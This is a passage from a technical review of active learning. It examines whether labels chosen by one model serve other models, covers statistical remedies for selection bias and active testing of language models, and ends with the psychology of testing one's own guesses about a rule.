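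The timing of the mismatch suggests why entropy did badly at first. In early rounds, different models chose similar texts with BADGE but not with entropy, yet by the end the complete sets chosen with entropy were the most alike. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that this comes from how each method moves along the decision boundary. A model that is unsure about one text is usually unsure about similar ones, so entropy tends to fill a batch from one small part of the boundary, and another model may start with a different part. A consumer that gets its first few hundred labels from the selector's parts then has many examples from places it would not have chosen and few from elsewhere. After enough rounds, both models have covered most of the boundary. BADGE spreads each batch along the boundary from the start, so its early choices depend less on which model is choosing.

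This account is a conjecture, and the core-set results don't fit a simple link between similarity and success. Core-set's choices differed the most between models, yet only 4 of its 24 transfers were negative over the whole curve. A varied sample can apparently work well for a consumer model even when it differs from the sample that model would have chosen.

### Transfers between image classifiers

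Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, proposed labeling the images that need the smallest change to alter a network's answer. Small changes that alter one network's answer often alter another's, so they expected images chosen using one network to be useful for training others. They tested this with two convolutional networks, LeNet5 and VGG8, on handwritten digits, simple drawings, and photographs of shoes and bags.

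With 1,000 labels, five of the six transfers beat random choice. VGG8 reached 97.80% on the digits with images chosen by LeNet5, against 94.46% with random images. The exception was LeNet5 on the drawings. It reached 89.23% with images chosen by VGG8, 89.42% with random images, and 91.09% with images it chose itself.

The method also adds the altered copy of each chosen image to the training set, so every label supplies two training examples and the comparison with random images is uneven. But Core-set, which adds no copies, also beat random choice in five of the six transfers, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, so the extra copies do not explain the whole result.

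Go and Kim (2023), in *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Choices made by a different network gave the consumer no advantage over random ones. After the fourth round of selection, the consumer had the following accuracy:

| Method | Same model chose | Different network chose | Different network chose, after also learning from unlabelled images |
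|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 79.3% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Core-set | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| BADGE | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70.8% |

With a different network as selector, entropy lost 8.3 points and BADGE 1.8. Jelenić and colleagues found something similar for text in the early rounds. Learning from unlabelled images usually makes a network better at the task, but here it made the selector's choices less useful to the consumer. Go and Kim take this as evidence that an image's value depends on how the consumer learns as well as on the data. A more advanced selector may already be confident about images that a simpler consumer still needs to learn from.

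The two image studies used different networks and different pictures, and neither shows why their results disagree. Digits and simple drawings are easier to classify than photographs of objects, so the same examples may be more likely to be hard for two networks.

### Why the results disagree

The studies that report enough detail can be put side by side:

| Study and task | Own choices beat random | Another model's choices beat random |
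|---|---|---|
| Tomanek and Morik, general data | – | 45 of 60 |
| Tomanek and Morik, finding names | – | 36 of 40 |
| Hu and colleagues, text classification | 19 of 21 | 21 of 42 |
| Lowell and colleagues, text classification | 60.9% | 37.5% |
| Jelenić and colleagues, text classification | 25 of 36 | 40 of 72 |

Some of the spread comes from how each study counts successes. Jelenić and colleagues required a statistically significant gain, while Lowell and colleagues counted any difference in the averages, even one of 0.1 points. Jelenić and colleagues also treat a neutral transfer as a success, which would bring their total to 55 of 72. A team that only wants to avoid harm might agree, but a team that has built and run a selector would expect a gain.

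How much a consumer gains from chosen labels depends heavily on the task. Selection can help any consumer when random examples are mostly uninformative, as with the rare headlines. Finding names may be a similar case, because most words in a text are not names and many sentences contain none. Labelling whole sentences also adds words that the selector was confident about, and some of these may be useful to another model. Neither study of names tested this explanation. In the text collections with classes of equal size, random examples already contain plenty of each class, and any further gain depends more on exactly where a particular model draws the boundary between classes.

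The two studies with neural text classifiers used two of the same collections. On the subjective and objective statements, Lowell and colleagues found active learning more reliable than on any other collection, and Jelenić and colleagues found that all 18 transfers were positive. On the sorted questions, Lowell and colleagues got consistently poor results. Jelenić and colleagues found 7 positive and 8 negative transfers there over the whole curve, but 16 positive and none negative when they excluded the first 500 labels.

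Lowell and colleagues' figures for the questions are compatible with this. With entropy, none of the six transfers beat random sampling at the smaller training-set size (about 480 labelled questions), and four did at the larger (about 950). Their other collections do not show this improvement. Over all four collections, 10 of 24 entropy transfers beat random sampling at each size, so waiting for more labels is not a general solution.

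The choice of consumer model also matters, but its effect depends on the task, as Tomanek and Morik concluded. Naive Bayes was the consumer in 7 of their 15 failures on general data, yet it did well with examples selected by the support vector machine in Hu and colleagues' text collections. Among the pretrained models, ELECTRA was the consumer in 9 of the 17 negative transfers.

Pretraining may also help explain why Jelenić and colleagues had better results than Lowell and colleagues. The LSTM started with word meanings learned from other text, but it had to learn how to combine them from the labelled examples. BERT and related models had already learned much of this in pretraining, so they may have depended less on which examples they received. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their selection methods, and no experiment here changes only the pretraining.

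### Language models that select data for other language models

All of these experiments are now dated. The largest language models they used were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and a current model with 70 billion parameters is about 600 times as large. Recent work often uses a small language model to select data for a large one, because running the large model over a whole collection takes a lot of computation. In most of this work the data already have labels, so the problem is different.

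A model that filters labelled data can use the labels, which are unavailable when it chooses what to label. In the four-group example from earlier, the learner never queried group B because it predicted − for every point there with high confidence. A filter would have the + labels from that group, and those predictions would show up as large errors. Filtering can therefore correct this kind of mistake, which active learning leaves hidden, so success at filtering is only indirect evidence about choosing what to label.

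*SPICE* (2026) tests such a filter on examples for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to tasks. Different models selected training data for Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming was:

| Model that selected the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B itself | 67.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 67.1 |
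| Qwen2-0.5B | 67.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 65.9 |

A model from the consumer's family with a fourteenth of its parameters did almost as well as the consumer itself at selecting data. A model of the same size from another family did 1.3 points worse. This suggests that family matters more than size, although the comparison included only one model from another family. Small models also selected data for models in their own family with 70 billion or more parameters, and fine-tuning on the selected tenth matched or beat fine-tuning on all the data. As with Prabhu and colleagues' larger language model, this comparison does not show that the selected tenth was better than a random tenth.

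*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) includes a random baseline. It studies pretraining text, which needs no human-written labels because the model learns by predicting the next word. It used models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to select text for a 760-million-parameter model. The selection method estimates how each piece of text affects performance on a target task, which was either answering questions about a passage or predicting its last word.

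Every selector's choices were much better than random text. As the computing power used to train the selector was reduced, the benefit stayed about the same down to a quarter of what the consumer's training used, then began to fall. This is good evidence that small models can stand in for larger ones of the same design. But the selectors, unlike random choice, were looking for text that helps with a known task. Uncertainty sampling doesn't use comparable information about which examples will be useful.

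*σTransfer* (2026) comes closer to the original problem. It sets up small and large networks so that the small one's uncertainty carries over to the large one, then uses the small network to choose which examples to label for the large one. One experiment uses handwritten digits and repeats the selection with 20 random starts. The small network's layers are 128 units wide and the large network's are 4,096. The comparison also includes the large network's own choices and random ones.

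Of the network set-ups compared, *σTransfer* gave the closest agreement between small and large models about which data to label, at every selector size and every starting number of labels. In the paper's related experiment on language models, a setting that affects the model's uncertainty was tuned on the small model and then used in the large one. Averaged over ten tasks, this raised the large model's prediction loss by 0.0014 compared with tuning the setting on the large model directly, while the increase under the standard set-up was 0.013.

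These networks have the same design and differ mainly in size, so they are much more alike than most pairs in the older studies. With this approach, a team that already knows what the consumer will be can build a selector to match it, instead of hoping that an available small model will suit. This does not help a team whose labels must serve a model that doesn't exist yet, or one from a different family. *SPICE* found the larger loss between families, even when the selector could see the labels.

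## Ways to correct or limit the bias

A team that knows which model will be trained on the labels can use a matching model to choose the examples, but both models may then miss the same region of the data. Other remedies change which examples the learner selects for labeling, how much weight each label gets, or how the team tests the finished model.

### Query wherever the surviving rules disagree

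Uncertainty sampling missed group B because it followed a single threshold when many others still fitted the labels. CAL, a method that Dasgupta names after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, uses the whole version space. Unlabelled examples arrive one at a time, and the learner handles each one as follows:

1. It checks whether all the rules in the version space give the example the same label.
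2. If they do, it infers that label and makes no query.
3. If they disagree, it queries the example and discards every rule that contradicts the answer.

Most version spaces are too large to list, but the learner can check whether the surviving rules disagree about a new example by training twice, once with the example labelled + and once with it labelled −. The rules disagree if each run finds a rule that fits all the labels.

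In the four-group example, CAL queries the first point that arrives from B, even if all its earlier labels are from A and D. But CAL assumes that some threshold fits every label, which is false in this example. As before, a single − label from the lower half of C eliminates the best threshold. If CAL has already received a + label from B, no threshold remains.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, solve this by tolerating some mistakes. Their method, DHM, keeps queried labels separate from inferred ones. For each new example, it trains two rules, one that labels the example + and one that labels it −. Each rule must agree with every inferred label and make as few mistakes as possible on the queried ones. If the rules' error rates differ by more than an allowance $\Delta$, DHM infers the better rule's label. Otherwise, it queries the label.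 The allowance shrinks as more examples arrive.

In the four-group example, DHM starts by querying points from B, because thresholds on either side of B have similar error rates. As points accumulate, the error rate settles at 2.5% for the best threshold and 5% for the threshold at 5. Once the allowance falls below this difference, DHM infers + for new points in the lower half of C. These labels are wrong, but the best threshold gives the same ones. All the rules still under consideration agree on them, so each wrong label changes every rule's error rate by the same amount, without changing their ranking. Every point that arrives gets a label, either queried or inferred, so the labelled points have the same distribution as the population.

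The labels that DHM infers are safe to reuse only for models with the same hypothesis class. A model from another class that could have classified C correctly would learn DHM's mistakes there. A team could keep only the queried labels, but those are a skewed sample.

### How many labels this takes

The saving depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Let the distance between two rules be the share of the population that they label differently, and let $D(r)$ be the share of the population on which the rules within distance $r$ of the best one disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

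$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{D(r)}{r},$$

the largest value that this ratio can take.

For thresholds, the rules within distance 1% of the best one lie in the 1% of the population on either side of it. They disagree on 2% of the population, so the ratio is 2, and it is at most 2 at any other distance. The ratio can be much larger for intervals. If the true interval holds 1% of the population, the rules within a distance just over 1% include tiny intervals anywhere on the line. Together they disagree about every point, so $\theta$ is at least 100. The earlier search for a short stretch of + labels, which took about 100 random queries, was difficult for the same reason. After the learner has found the interval, the ratio is at most 4.

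Let $d$ be the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1. If the class contains the true rule, the number of labels needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ is at most about

$$\theta\, d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for CAL, compared with }\; \frac{d}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for random sampling.}$$

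If the best rule has error $\nu$ and the learner has to come within $\varepsilon$ of it, the numbers are about

$$\theta\left(d\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \;\text{ for DHM and }\; \frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d\nu}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for random sampling.}$$

These formulas leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, so only the comparison is meaningful. With $\nu = 5\%$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $d = 1$, the terms containing $\varepsilon^2$ are $25\theta$ for DHM and 500 for random sampling. For thresholds, $\theta$ is 2, so the DHM term is 50, a tenth of the term for random sampling. Dasgupta and colleagues count only distances of at least $\nu + \varepsilon$, which caps $\theta$ at $1/(\nu+\varepsilon)$, or about 17 here, and the DHM term at about 417. In the worst case, DHM therefore saves very few labels, but it never needs many more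 than the standard bound for random sampling.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) closed this gap with an algorithm that removes $\theta$ from the leading term, leaving a saving by a factor proportional to $\nu$. Every hypothesis class therefore benefits from active learning, even when its best rule makes mistakes. Whether this was true had been an open question for two decades.

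DHM can still need many labels in practice, because the allowance has to be safe for any population. Under Dasgupta and colleagues' formula, with a 5% risk of failure, DHM would need to process about 62,000 points from the four groups to rule out the threshold at 5. By then it would have queried every point from B and from the lower half of C, which comes to more than 4,600 labels. A random sample of 500 usually identifies the better threshold, although a guarantee of the same kind would require far more than 500 random labels too.

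To test DHM with a better allowance, Dasgupta used the smallest one that kept the best rule under consideration, although a real learner could not know this value. The data had ten features and two overlapping classes, and the best linear rule had 5% error. DHM queried fewer than 70 of 500 points. After 50 queries, its error matched that of random sampling with about 500 labels, but it had no advantage over random sampling until the error had fallen to about 8%.

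DHM's guarantee requires finding the rule with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally intractable for linear rules with many features. With a very flexible class of models that can fit any set of labels, the learner would also have to query every example, because the class always contains two rules that fit the known labels and disagree about the next example.

### Query at random and reweight the answers

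Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford introduced importance-weighted active learning in 2009. For each example $x$ that arrives, the learner calculates a probability $P_x > 0$ and queries the label with that probability. It stores each label it obtains with importance weight $1/P_x$, which corrects for the differences in the examples' chances of being queried.

Suppose 1,000 points arrive from the four groups. The learner queries every point from C, where its current boundary lies, and a random tenth of the others:

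| Group | Points | Chance of a query | Labels, on average | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 0.1 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| B | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| D | 450 | 0.1 | 45 | 10 | 450 |

Of the 145 labels, the threshold at 5 gets the five from B wrong, an apparent error of 3.4%, and the threshold at 1.25 gets 25 from C wrong, or 17%. Without weights, the threshold at 5 therefore looks better, although it is the worse rule. With the weights, its mistakes count as 50 out of 1,000 and those of the threshold at 1.25 count as 25, which gives the true errors of 5% and 2.5%.

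Weighting each labelled example by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the bias, as long as every example has a nonzero probability of being selected. An example selected with probability $P_x$ counts $1/P_x$ times, so on average it counts $P_x \times 1/P_x = 1$ time, as it would if the learner had labelled everything. With enough labels, a learner that uses these weights reaches the same rule as one trained on randomly chosen examples.

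A single run can still go wrong. In about 11% of runs of this example, two or fewer labels come from B by chance. Those labels count as at most 20 mistakes, compared with 25 from C, so the worse threshold looks better. The risk would be similar with 145 purely random labels.

The probabilities come from a comparison like DHM's. Let $G_k$ be the difference in error, on the labels so far, between the best rule and the best rule that gives example $k$ the other label. In the version that van Tulder and Loog describe, the learner queries example $k$ with probability

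$$P_k = C_0\,\frac{1+G_k}{G_k^2}\cdot\frac{\log k}{k-1},$$

or with certainty if this comes to more than 1. The constant $C_0$ sets how many labels the learner requests overall. After 1,000 examples with $C_0 = 0.01$, a difference of 2.5 percentage points gives a query probability of 11% and a weight of about 9. With a difference of 50 points the probability is only 0.04%, so if the learner does happen to query such an example, its label counts about 2,400 times. That is more than all the examples seen so far.

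Van Tulder and Loog built a data set to show the damage that such weights can do. It has two dense clusters surrounded by a very sparse circle of outliers, each with the opposite label to its nearest cluster. A linear model chose the examples, and the consumer was quadratic discriminant analysis, which summarises each class by its average and spread. When 10,000 unlabelled examples were available, the consumer's error was 2.1% with the weighted labels and 1.6% with random ones. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted the consumer's fit.

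This result took some effort to produce because it required outliers of a specific density and did not appear in small samples or with linear consumers. However, it is not unusual for a population to contain regions that the learner rarely queries, as this one does.

### Reweighted labels on real data

The method's inventors expected its unbiased estimates to let other models reuse the labels. Van Tulder and Loog tested this on four data sets, using a linear model to choose the labels and six other kinds of model to reuse them. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

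On images of Arabic handwriting, a support vector machine with a polynomial boundary did better with the weighted labels than with random ones, and one with a more flexible boundary did about equally well with either. Both did much worse with uncertainty sampling than with random sampling. On a mushroom data set, the weighted labels gave results close to those of random sampling, while uncertainty sampling again did much worse, perhaps because it had ignored part of the data. Giving every region some chance of being queried seems to have prevented the worst failures, even where it did not improve on random sampling.

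The weighted labels were sometimes worse than random ones, particularly on simulated lung cancer data. Weighting all the labels equally improved the results in many of these cases, most often for consumers based on class averages and spreads. Heavy weights may have been the problem, because one heavily weighted point can move an average a long way. But on the handwriting images, the same selection worked with weights and failed without them, so dropping the weights is not a general fix.

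Weights cannot add detail that the labels lack. In the example with 1,000 points, the 45 labels from A represent 450 points, but they show the correct label in only 45 places. Counting each label ten times does not help a model that reuses the labels find a small irregularity inside A.

### Sample from groups in the pool

Dasgupta and Hsu's hierarchical sampling uses similarities among the examples in the pool, which can be measured without labels. A clustering program first arranges the pool in a tree, with all the examples at the top, two large clusters below, and smaller clusters inside those. The learner starts with the whole pool as one cluster. It queries random examples from the current clusters and splits a cluster when the labels show that its parts are purer. When the labeling budget runs out, every example gets the majority label of its cluster.

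Three rules keep the estimates sound:

- The learner may choose a cluster but not an example within it. Its labels are then a random sample of that cluster, from which it can calculate how mixed the cluster is. For example, if 20 random labels are all +, the share of − in the cluster is below 14% with 95% confidence.
- Clusters may split but never merge or exchange members, so an old label is also a random draw from the smaller cluster into which it falls.
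- The labels may decide when a cluster splits but not where. The tree is therefore fixed before the first query.

In the four-group example, the tree might first separate A and B from C and D. Random labels show that the cluster of C and D is mostly + and the cluster of A and B is mostly −. Further labels show that D is pure, and the learner nearly stops querying there. B makes up 10% of the cluster it shares with A, so 29 random labels from that cluster have a better than 95% chance of including at least one from B. Reaching the same 95% chance takes 59 random labels from the whole population.

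The learner is also not limited to thresholds. If it divides the pool into A, B, D and the two halves of C, it can label every point correctly, whereas the best threshold has 2.5% error. The choice of queries depends on the clusters and not on any classifier, so a team can train any model on the finished labels. Those labels can contain mistakes, however. If the budget runs out while A and B still share a cluster, every point in B is mislabeled −.

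Dasgupta and Hsu prove that, when queries are spread across clusters in proportion to their size, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how well the tree matches the classes. If some division of the tree into $m$ clusters has an error of at most $\eta$ when each cluster gets its majority label, the learner needs about $m/\eta$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner's error is then at most three times the division's error, plus $\eta$.

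The adaptive version, which queries mixed clusters more often, can do worse than random sampling. Suppose the pool is split evenly between two clusters. The minority label makes up 5% of the first cluster and 50% of the second, so the learner makes ten times as many queries in the second. If the second cluster is equally mixed at every level of the tree, those queries don't reduce the errors. Splitting the first cluster might have removed all its errors, and the learner would have discovered this sooner with random sampling. The loss is limited, since it can only happen when even the best division leaves many errors.

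On real data, clusters rarely match the classes exactly. Dasgupta used a standard clustering method to group 10,000 images of the ten handwritten digits into a tree of clusters. Even with the best choice of 50 clusters from the tree, labelling each image with the most common digit in its cluster would mislabel 12% of the images. A small group that looks much like its neighbours can stay hidden inside a large cluster.

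### Add variety to each batch

A simpler way to use the pool is to require variety among the examples in each batch. Core-set and BADGE both do this, which may be why the examples selected with BADGE transferred to other language models better in the early rounds than those selected by entropy.

K-means, a common clustering method, assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. If it divides the four groups on the line into four clusters as compactly as possible, each group gets its own cluster, and one label from each shows that B is +. With three clusters, A and B share one, and the single label drawn from it comes from A nine times out of ten. Whether variety helps therefore depends on the number of clusters and on how the program measures distance. Unlike hierarchical sampling, these methods usually provide no estimate of the remaining error.

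*Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026) combines the two approaches in astronomy, to tell galaxies with active centres from star-forming ones. K-means guided the choice of the first labels, and from 50 labels onwards the learner queried uncertain galaxies. With 100 labels, the average F1 score over 1,000 runs was 0.928, compared with 0.916 for a version with a fixed selection and 0.899 for random sampling. The worst run scored 0.914, compared with 0.869 for random sampling, which matters because a real project gets only one run. The score weights classes by size, so it would barely drop if the learner missed a small group.

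### Keep some labels random

The most direct protection against missed regions is to spend part of the budget on random examples. As with the seed set, it takes about $3/q$ random labels to be fairly sure of getting one from a region with share $q$ of the population. One label may not be enough to change the model, as the earlier seed with a single point from B showed. Requiring at least five labels from the region roughly triples the number:

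| Region's share of the population | Random labels needed for one from the region | Random labels needed for five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |

Each entry is the number of random labels that gives a 95% chance of success. If a learner makes one query in ten at random, it needs ten times as many queries in total to reach these numbers. Random labels are therefore practical for finding regions of a few percent but inefficient for very small ones, where a targeted search may need fewer queries.

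How much performance the team loses by labelling some examples at random depends on how much active selection would have helped. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling when labels were scarce. Training on altered copies of the labelled examples, or also learning from the unlabelled ones, improved results by up to 60%. With gains from selection this small, replacing a tenth of the chosen labels with random ones should reduce performance very little. The loss is larger for rare classes, because a randomly chosen example hardly ever belongs to one.

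Labels on randomly sampled examples can also show how accurate the model is, as long as the team does not train on them. Actively chosen examples can hide errors, as in the four-group example, or exaggerate them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the easy examples, which are 95% of the population, and on 40% of the hard ones. Its true error rate is about 3%, but its error rate on a sample where half the examples are hard would be 20.5%. Without a random sample, a team has no reliable way to tell whether its chosen examples are hiding errors or exaggerating them.

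The drawback of a small random test is low precision. If the true error is 5%, an estimate from 100 random labels is typically off by about 2 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes 1,900 labels. A small test can reveal a large problem, but it can't show which of two good models is better.

### Unbiased estimates from a finite pool

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) develops weights for the usual case, where a learner picks examples from a fixed pool without repeats. Plain importance weights are wrong here because each query removes an example and changes the probabilities for the rest.

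Their first estimator, PURE, adds the known losses of the examples already picked to a weighted estimate for those still in the pool. It is unbiased, but it gives early examples more weight than later ones even when the learner picks completely at random. LURE, the improved version, averages the losses with the weights

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{1-r_m}{r_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool and $M$ is the number of labels. The ratio $r_m$ is the learner's probability of picking its $m$-th example, divided by the probability of picking that example uniformly from those still in the pool. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first example picked with ten times the uniform probability gets a weight of about 0.19, and one picked with a tenth of it gets about 9.1. If every pick is uniform, or if the learner labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1.

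Every example left in the pool must have some chance of selection. A method that always takes the top-scoring example can meet this condition by picking at random with a small probability, or by turning its scores into selection probabilities. If the learner can never pick some examples, the estimate leaves out their share of the loss. In the four-group example, the threshold at 5 makes all its mistakes in B, so a learner that never queries B would still estimate an error of zero after reweighting.

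### Why removing the bias can hurt a neural network

Farquhar and colleagues trained models with and without these weights. The weights clearly helped linear regression, which fits a straight line. A line cannot follow every point, so too many unusual points pull it away from the rest. With the weights, a few labels gave almost the same line as labels for the whole pool.

One experiment trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits with unequal classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, and the estimate also varied less between runs, but the network did slightly worse on the test set. In other versions of the experiment, including one with pictures of clothing, results with the weights were about the same as without them or slightly worse.

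Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, caused by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Selection bias makes the loss too high, because the chosen examples are harder than average. When the two biases are about the same size, they partly cancel, and removing only the selection bias increases the total bias. The linear model overfitted little, so removing the selection bias helped. Measurements of both biases in these experiments are consistent with this explanation.

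The problem in van Tulder and Loog's experiments was different. Removing the weights often helped fairly simple consumers, probably because a few heavy weights had made them unstable. A team considering weights for training should therefore check both how large the heaviest weights are and how flexible the model is.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for testing, with few reservations, because a model cannot have overfitted to test examples it has not trained on. A reweighted training set cannot replace a separate test, because the weights correct for how the learner picked the examples but not for the model having been fitted to their labels.

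### Testing language models with few labels

Active testing applies this idea to models that are already trained. It selects test examples for people to label so that a few labels give a precise estimate of the model's loss. Ideally, it would select each example with probability proportional to its loss, but the loss is unknown until the example is labeled. A second model, the surrogate, therefore predicts which examples will have high losses.

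*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to make active testing practical for large models. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate after new labels arrived. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few randomly chosen labelled examples in a language model's prompt and used that model as the surrogate throughout. They tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Across four data sets and up to 400 labels, LURE reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random testing, which would need almost 50% more labels to match that. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter model.

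The method did badly in one case, when the large model was both surrogate and target on film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced this to many wrong labels in the data. If both models are confident about an example, the learner is unlikely to pick it, so it gets a heavy weight if picked. A wrong label then adds a very large loss to the estimate. They also provide an estimate of the method's error to help a team notice such problems from a single run. Its 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing the true value 88% of the time.

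These tasks all require one label from a short list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used LURE to test models that write out an answer, including members of the GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5 families. LURE did not beat random testing on any of four benchmarks, which covered academic subjects, graduate-level science and the content of images. This was partly because the surrogate's uncertainty partly reflected different wordings of the same answer. But LURE still failed when they measured uncertainty over the answers' meanings. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the target model, and the heavy weights on those questions made the estimates unstable.

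Their alternative is stratified sampling, which, like hierarchical sampling, picks at random within groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. It then sets the number of labels for each group, draws that many questions at random from the group, and weights each group's average loss by the group's size. The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, as long as each group gets at least one label.

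In theory, each group should get labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its losses (Neyman allocation). Liu and colleagues approximate that spread by $\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.75$, where $p$ is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is between 0 and 0.5, so the expression stays between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question can count more than 1.67 times as much as any other. This prevents the extreme weights that spoiled LURE, but it limits how far the sample can concentrate on difficult questions.

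With 70 labels, this method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random testing. On average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

These savings are modest, but chosen test labels carry over to a new model better than chosen training labels do. Both LURE and the stratified estimate are unbiased for any fixed model that has not trained on the test examples, whichever model guided the selection. A team can therefore use the same labels to test a later model. If different questions are difficult for that model, the estimate will still be unbiased but less precise, possibly less precise than one from a random sample.

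## How people and language models test their own guesses about a rule

People who try to discover a rule by asking questions have the same problem as a classifier that picks its own training examples. All their evidence comes from questions they chose based on what they already believed. But people and language models can state their current guess in words, so an experimenter can check whether each question could have shown that guess to be wrong.

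### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about the relation between any three numbers. The rule was that the numbers increase. The students tried to find it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, and anyone who announced a wrong one could keep trying.

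The most common wrong guess was "numbers that increase by 2". A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both get a yes, as does every other set that increases by 2, because the rule only requires the numbers to increase. The set 6, 4, 2 gets a no, which is just as uninformative because the student would expect a no under either rule. Only a yes for a set that does not increase by 2, such as 2, 4, 7, can refute the guess.

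Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing, compared with fewer than four for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that contradicted their reasons.

Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted a student's reasons by the number that fit them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students and 0.24 for the 22. The ratio also rose when a student dropped one idea and moved on to another without deliberately trying to refute the first, because Wason compared each reason with every later set as well as the set it was written for.

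Students did not always give up a rule after hearing it was wrong. In more than half of cases, the next set they tried still fit the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them replaced "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones" with a rule about adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second, which describes the same sets. In the end, 21 of the 29 found the right rule.

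### When a fitting test can refute a guess

Psychologists often call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, object that the term mixes up two things: testing cases that the guess says will fit, and avoiding tests that could prove the guess wrong. Call a test fitting if the guess predicts a yes, and contradicting if it predicts a no. Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess overlaps with the true rule. For the guess "increasing by 2", the possibilities include:

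| True rule | The guess is | Fitting test that refutes it | Contradicting test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | none exists | 2, 4, 7 (yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 (no) | none exists |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1, 3, 5 (no) | 4, 6, 2 (yes) |

Suppose a student guesses "numbers that increase by 2" when the true rule is "consecutive even numbers". Testing only sets that break the guessed rule would never reveal the mistake, because those sets also break the true rule and every answer would be no, as the student predicted. Wason's students, in contrast, could not discover their mistake by testing only sets that fit their guess, because Wason had picked a rule broader than the guesses that 2, 4, 6 suggests.

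Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which of these situations they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that they can still judge which kind of test is more promising. Suppose that the true rule and the guess each cover a share $p$ of all cases, and that the person picks a test at random from inside or outside the guess. Then

$$P(\text{a fitting test refutes the guess}) = \frac{1-p}{p}\; P(\text{a contradicting test refutes it}).$$

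For example, if the guess and the rule each cover 10% of all cases, and 8% of all cases fall under both, a fitting test has a 20% chance of revealing a mistake in the guess. A contradicting test uses one of the 90% of cases outside the guess. The rule covers only 2% of all cases there, so the chance of revealing a mistake is about 2.2%. Fitting tests are better whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases, which Klayman and Ha think is usual. For instance, far fewer than half of people have any particular disease.

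The 2-4-6 task violates the assumption that the guess covers about as many cases as the rule. The rule is that the three numbers increase, and the guess is that they increase by 2. Of all ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, about one in six fits the rule, but only about one in 10,000 fits the guess. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so testing one never refutes the guess. Testing a random triple that doesn't fit the guess refutes it about 16% of the time.

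The choice of which cases to test can also depend on which mistake matters more. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people, and so has good reason to check the applicants the current rule would accept. With a serious infectious disease, missing a case is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to check people the rule would clear.

Another way to find cases that a guess leaves out is to check whether it covers known members. In the example with 10% and 8%, this finds a missed case 20% of the time, compared with 2.2% for contradicting tests. That is a good argument for the guided learning that Attenberg and Provost tested, in which people search for examples of a rare class. The method only works if somebody can find members without using the guess.

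Klayman and Ha also describe a small change that made the 2-4-6 task much easier. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenter called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED". People tried even fewer contradicting tests than usual. But they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tried fitting tests for each, and a fitting test for MED is often a contradicting test for DAX.

### Testing inside the guess or at its edge

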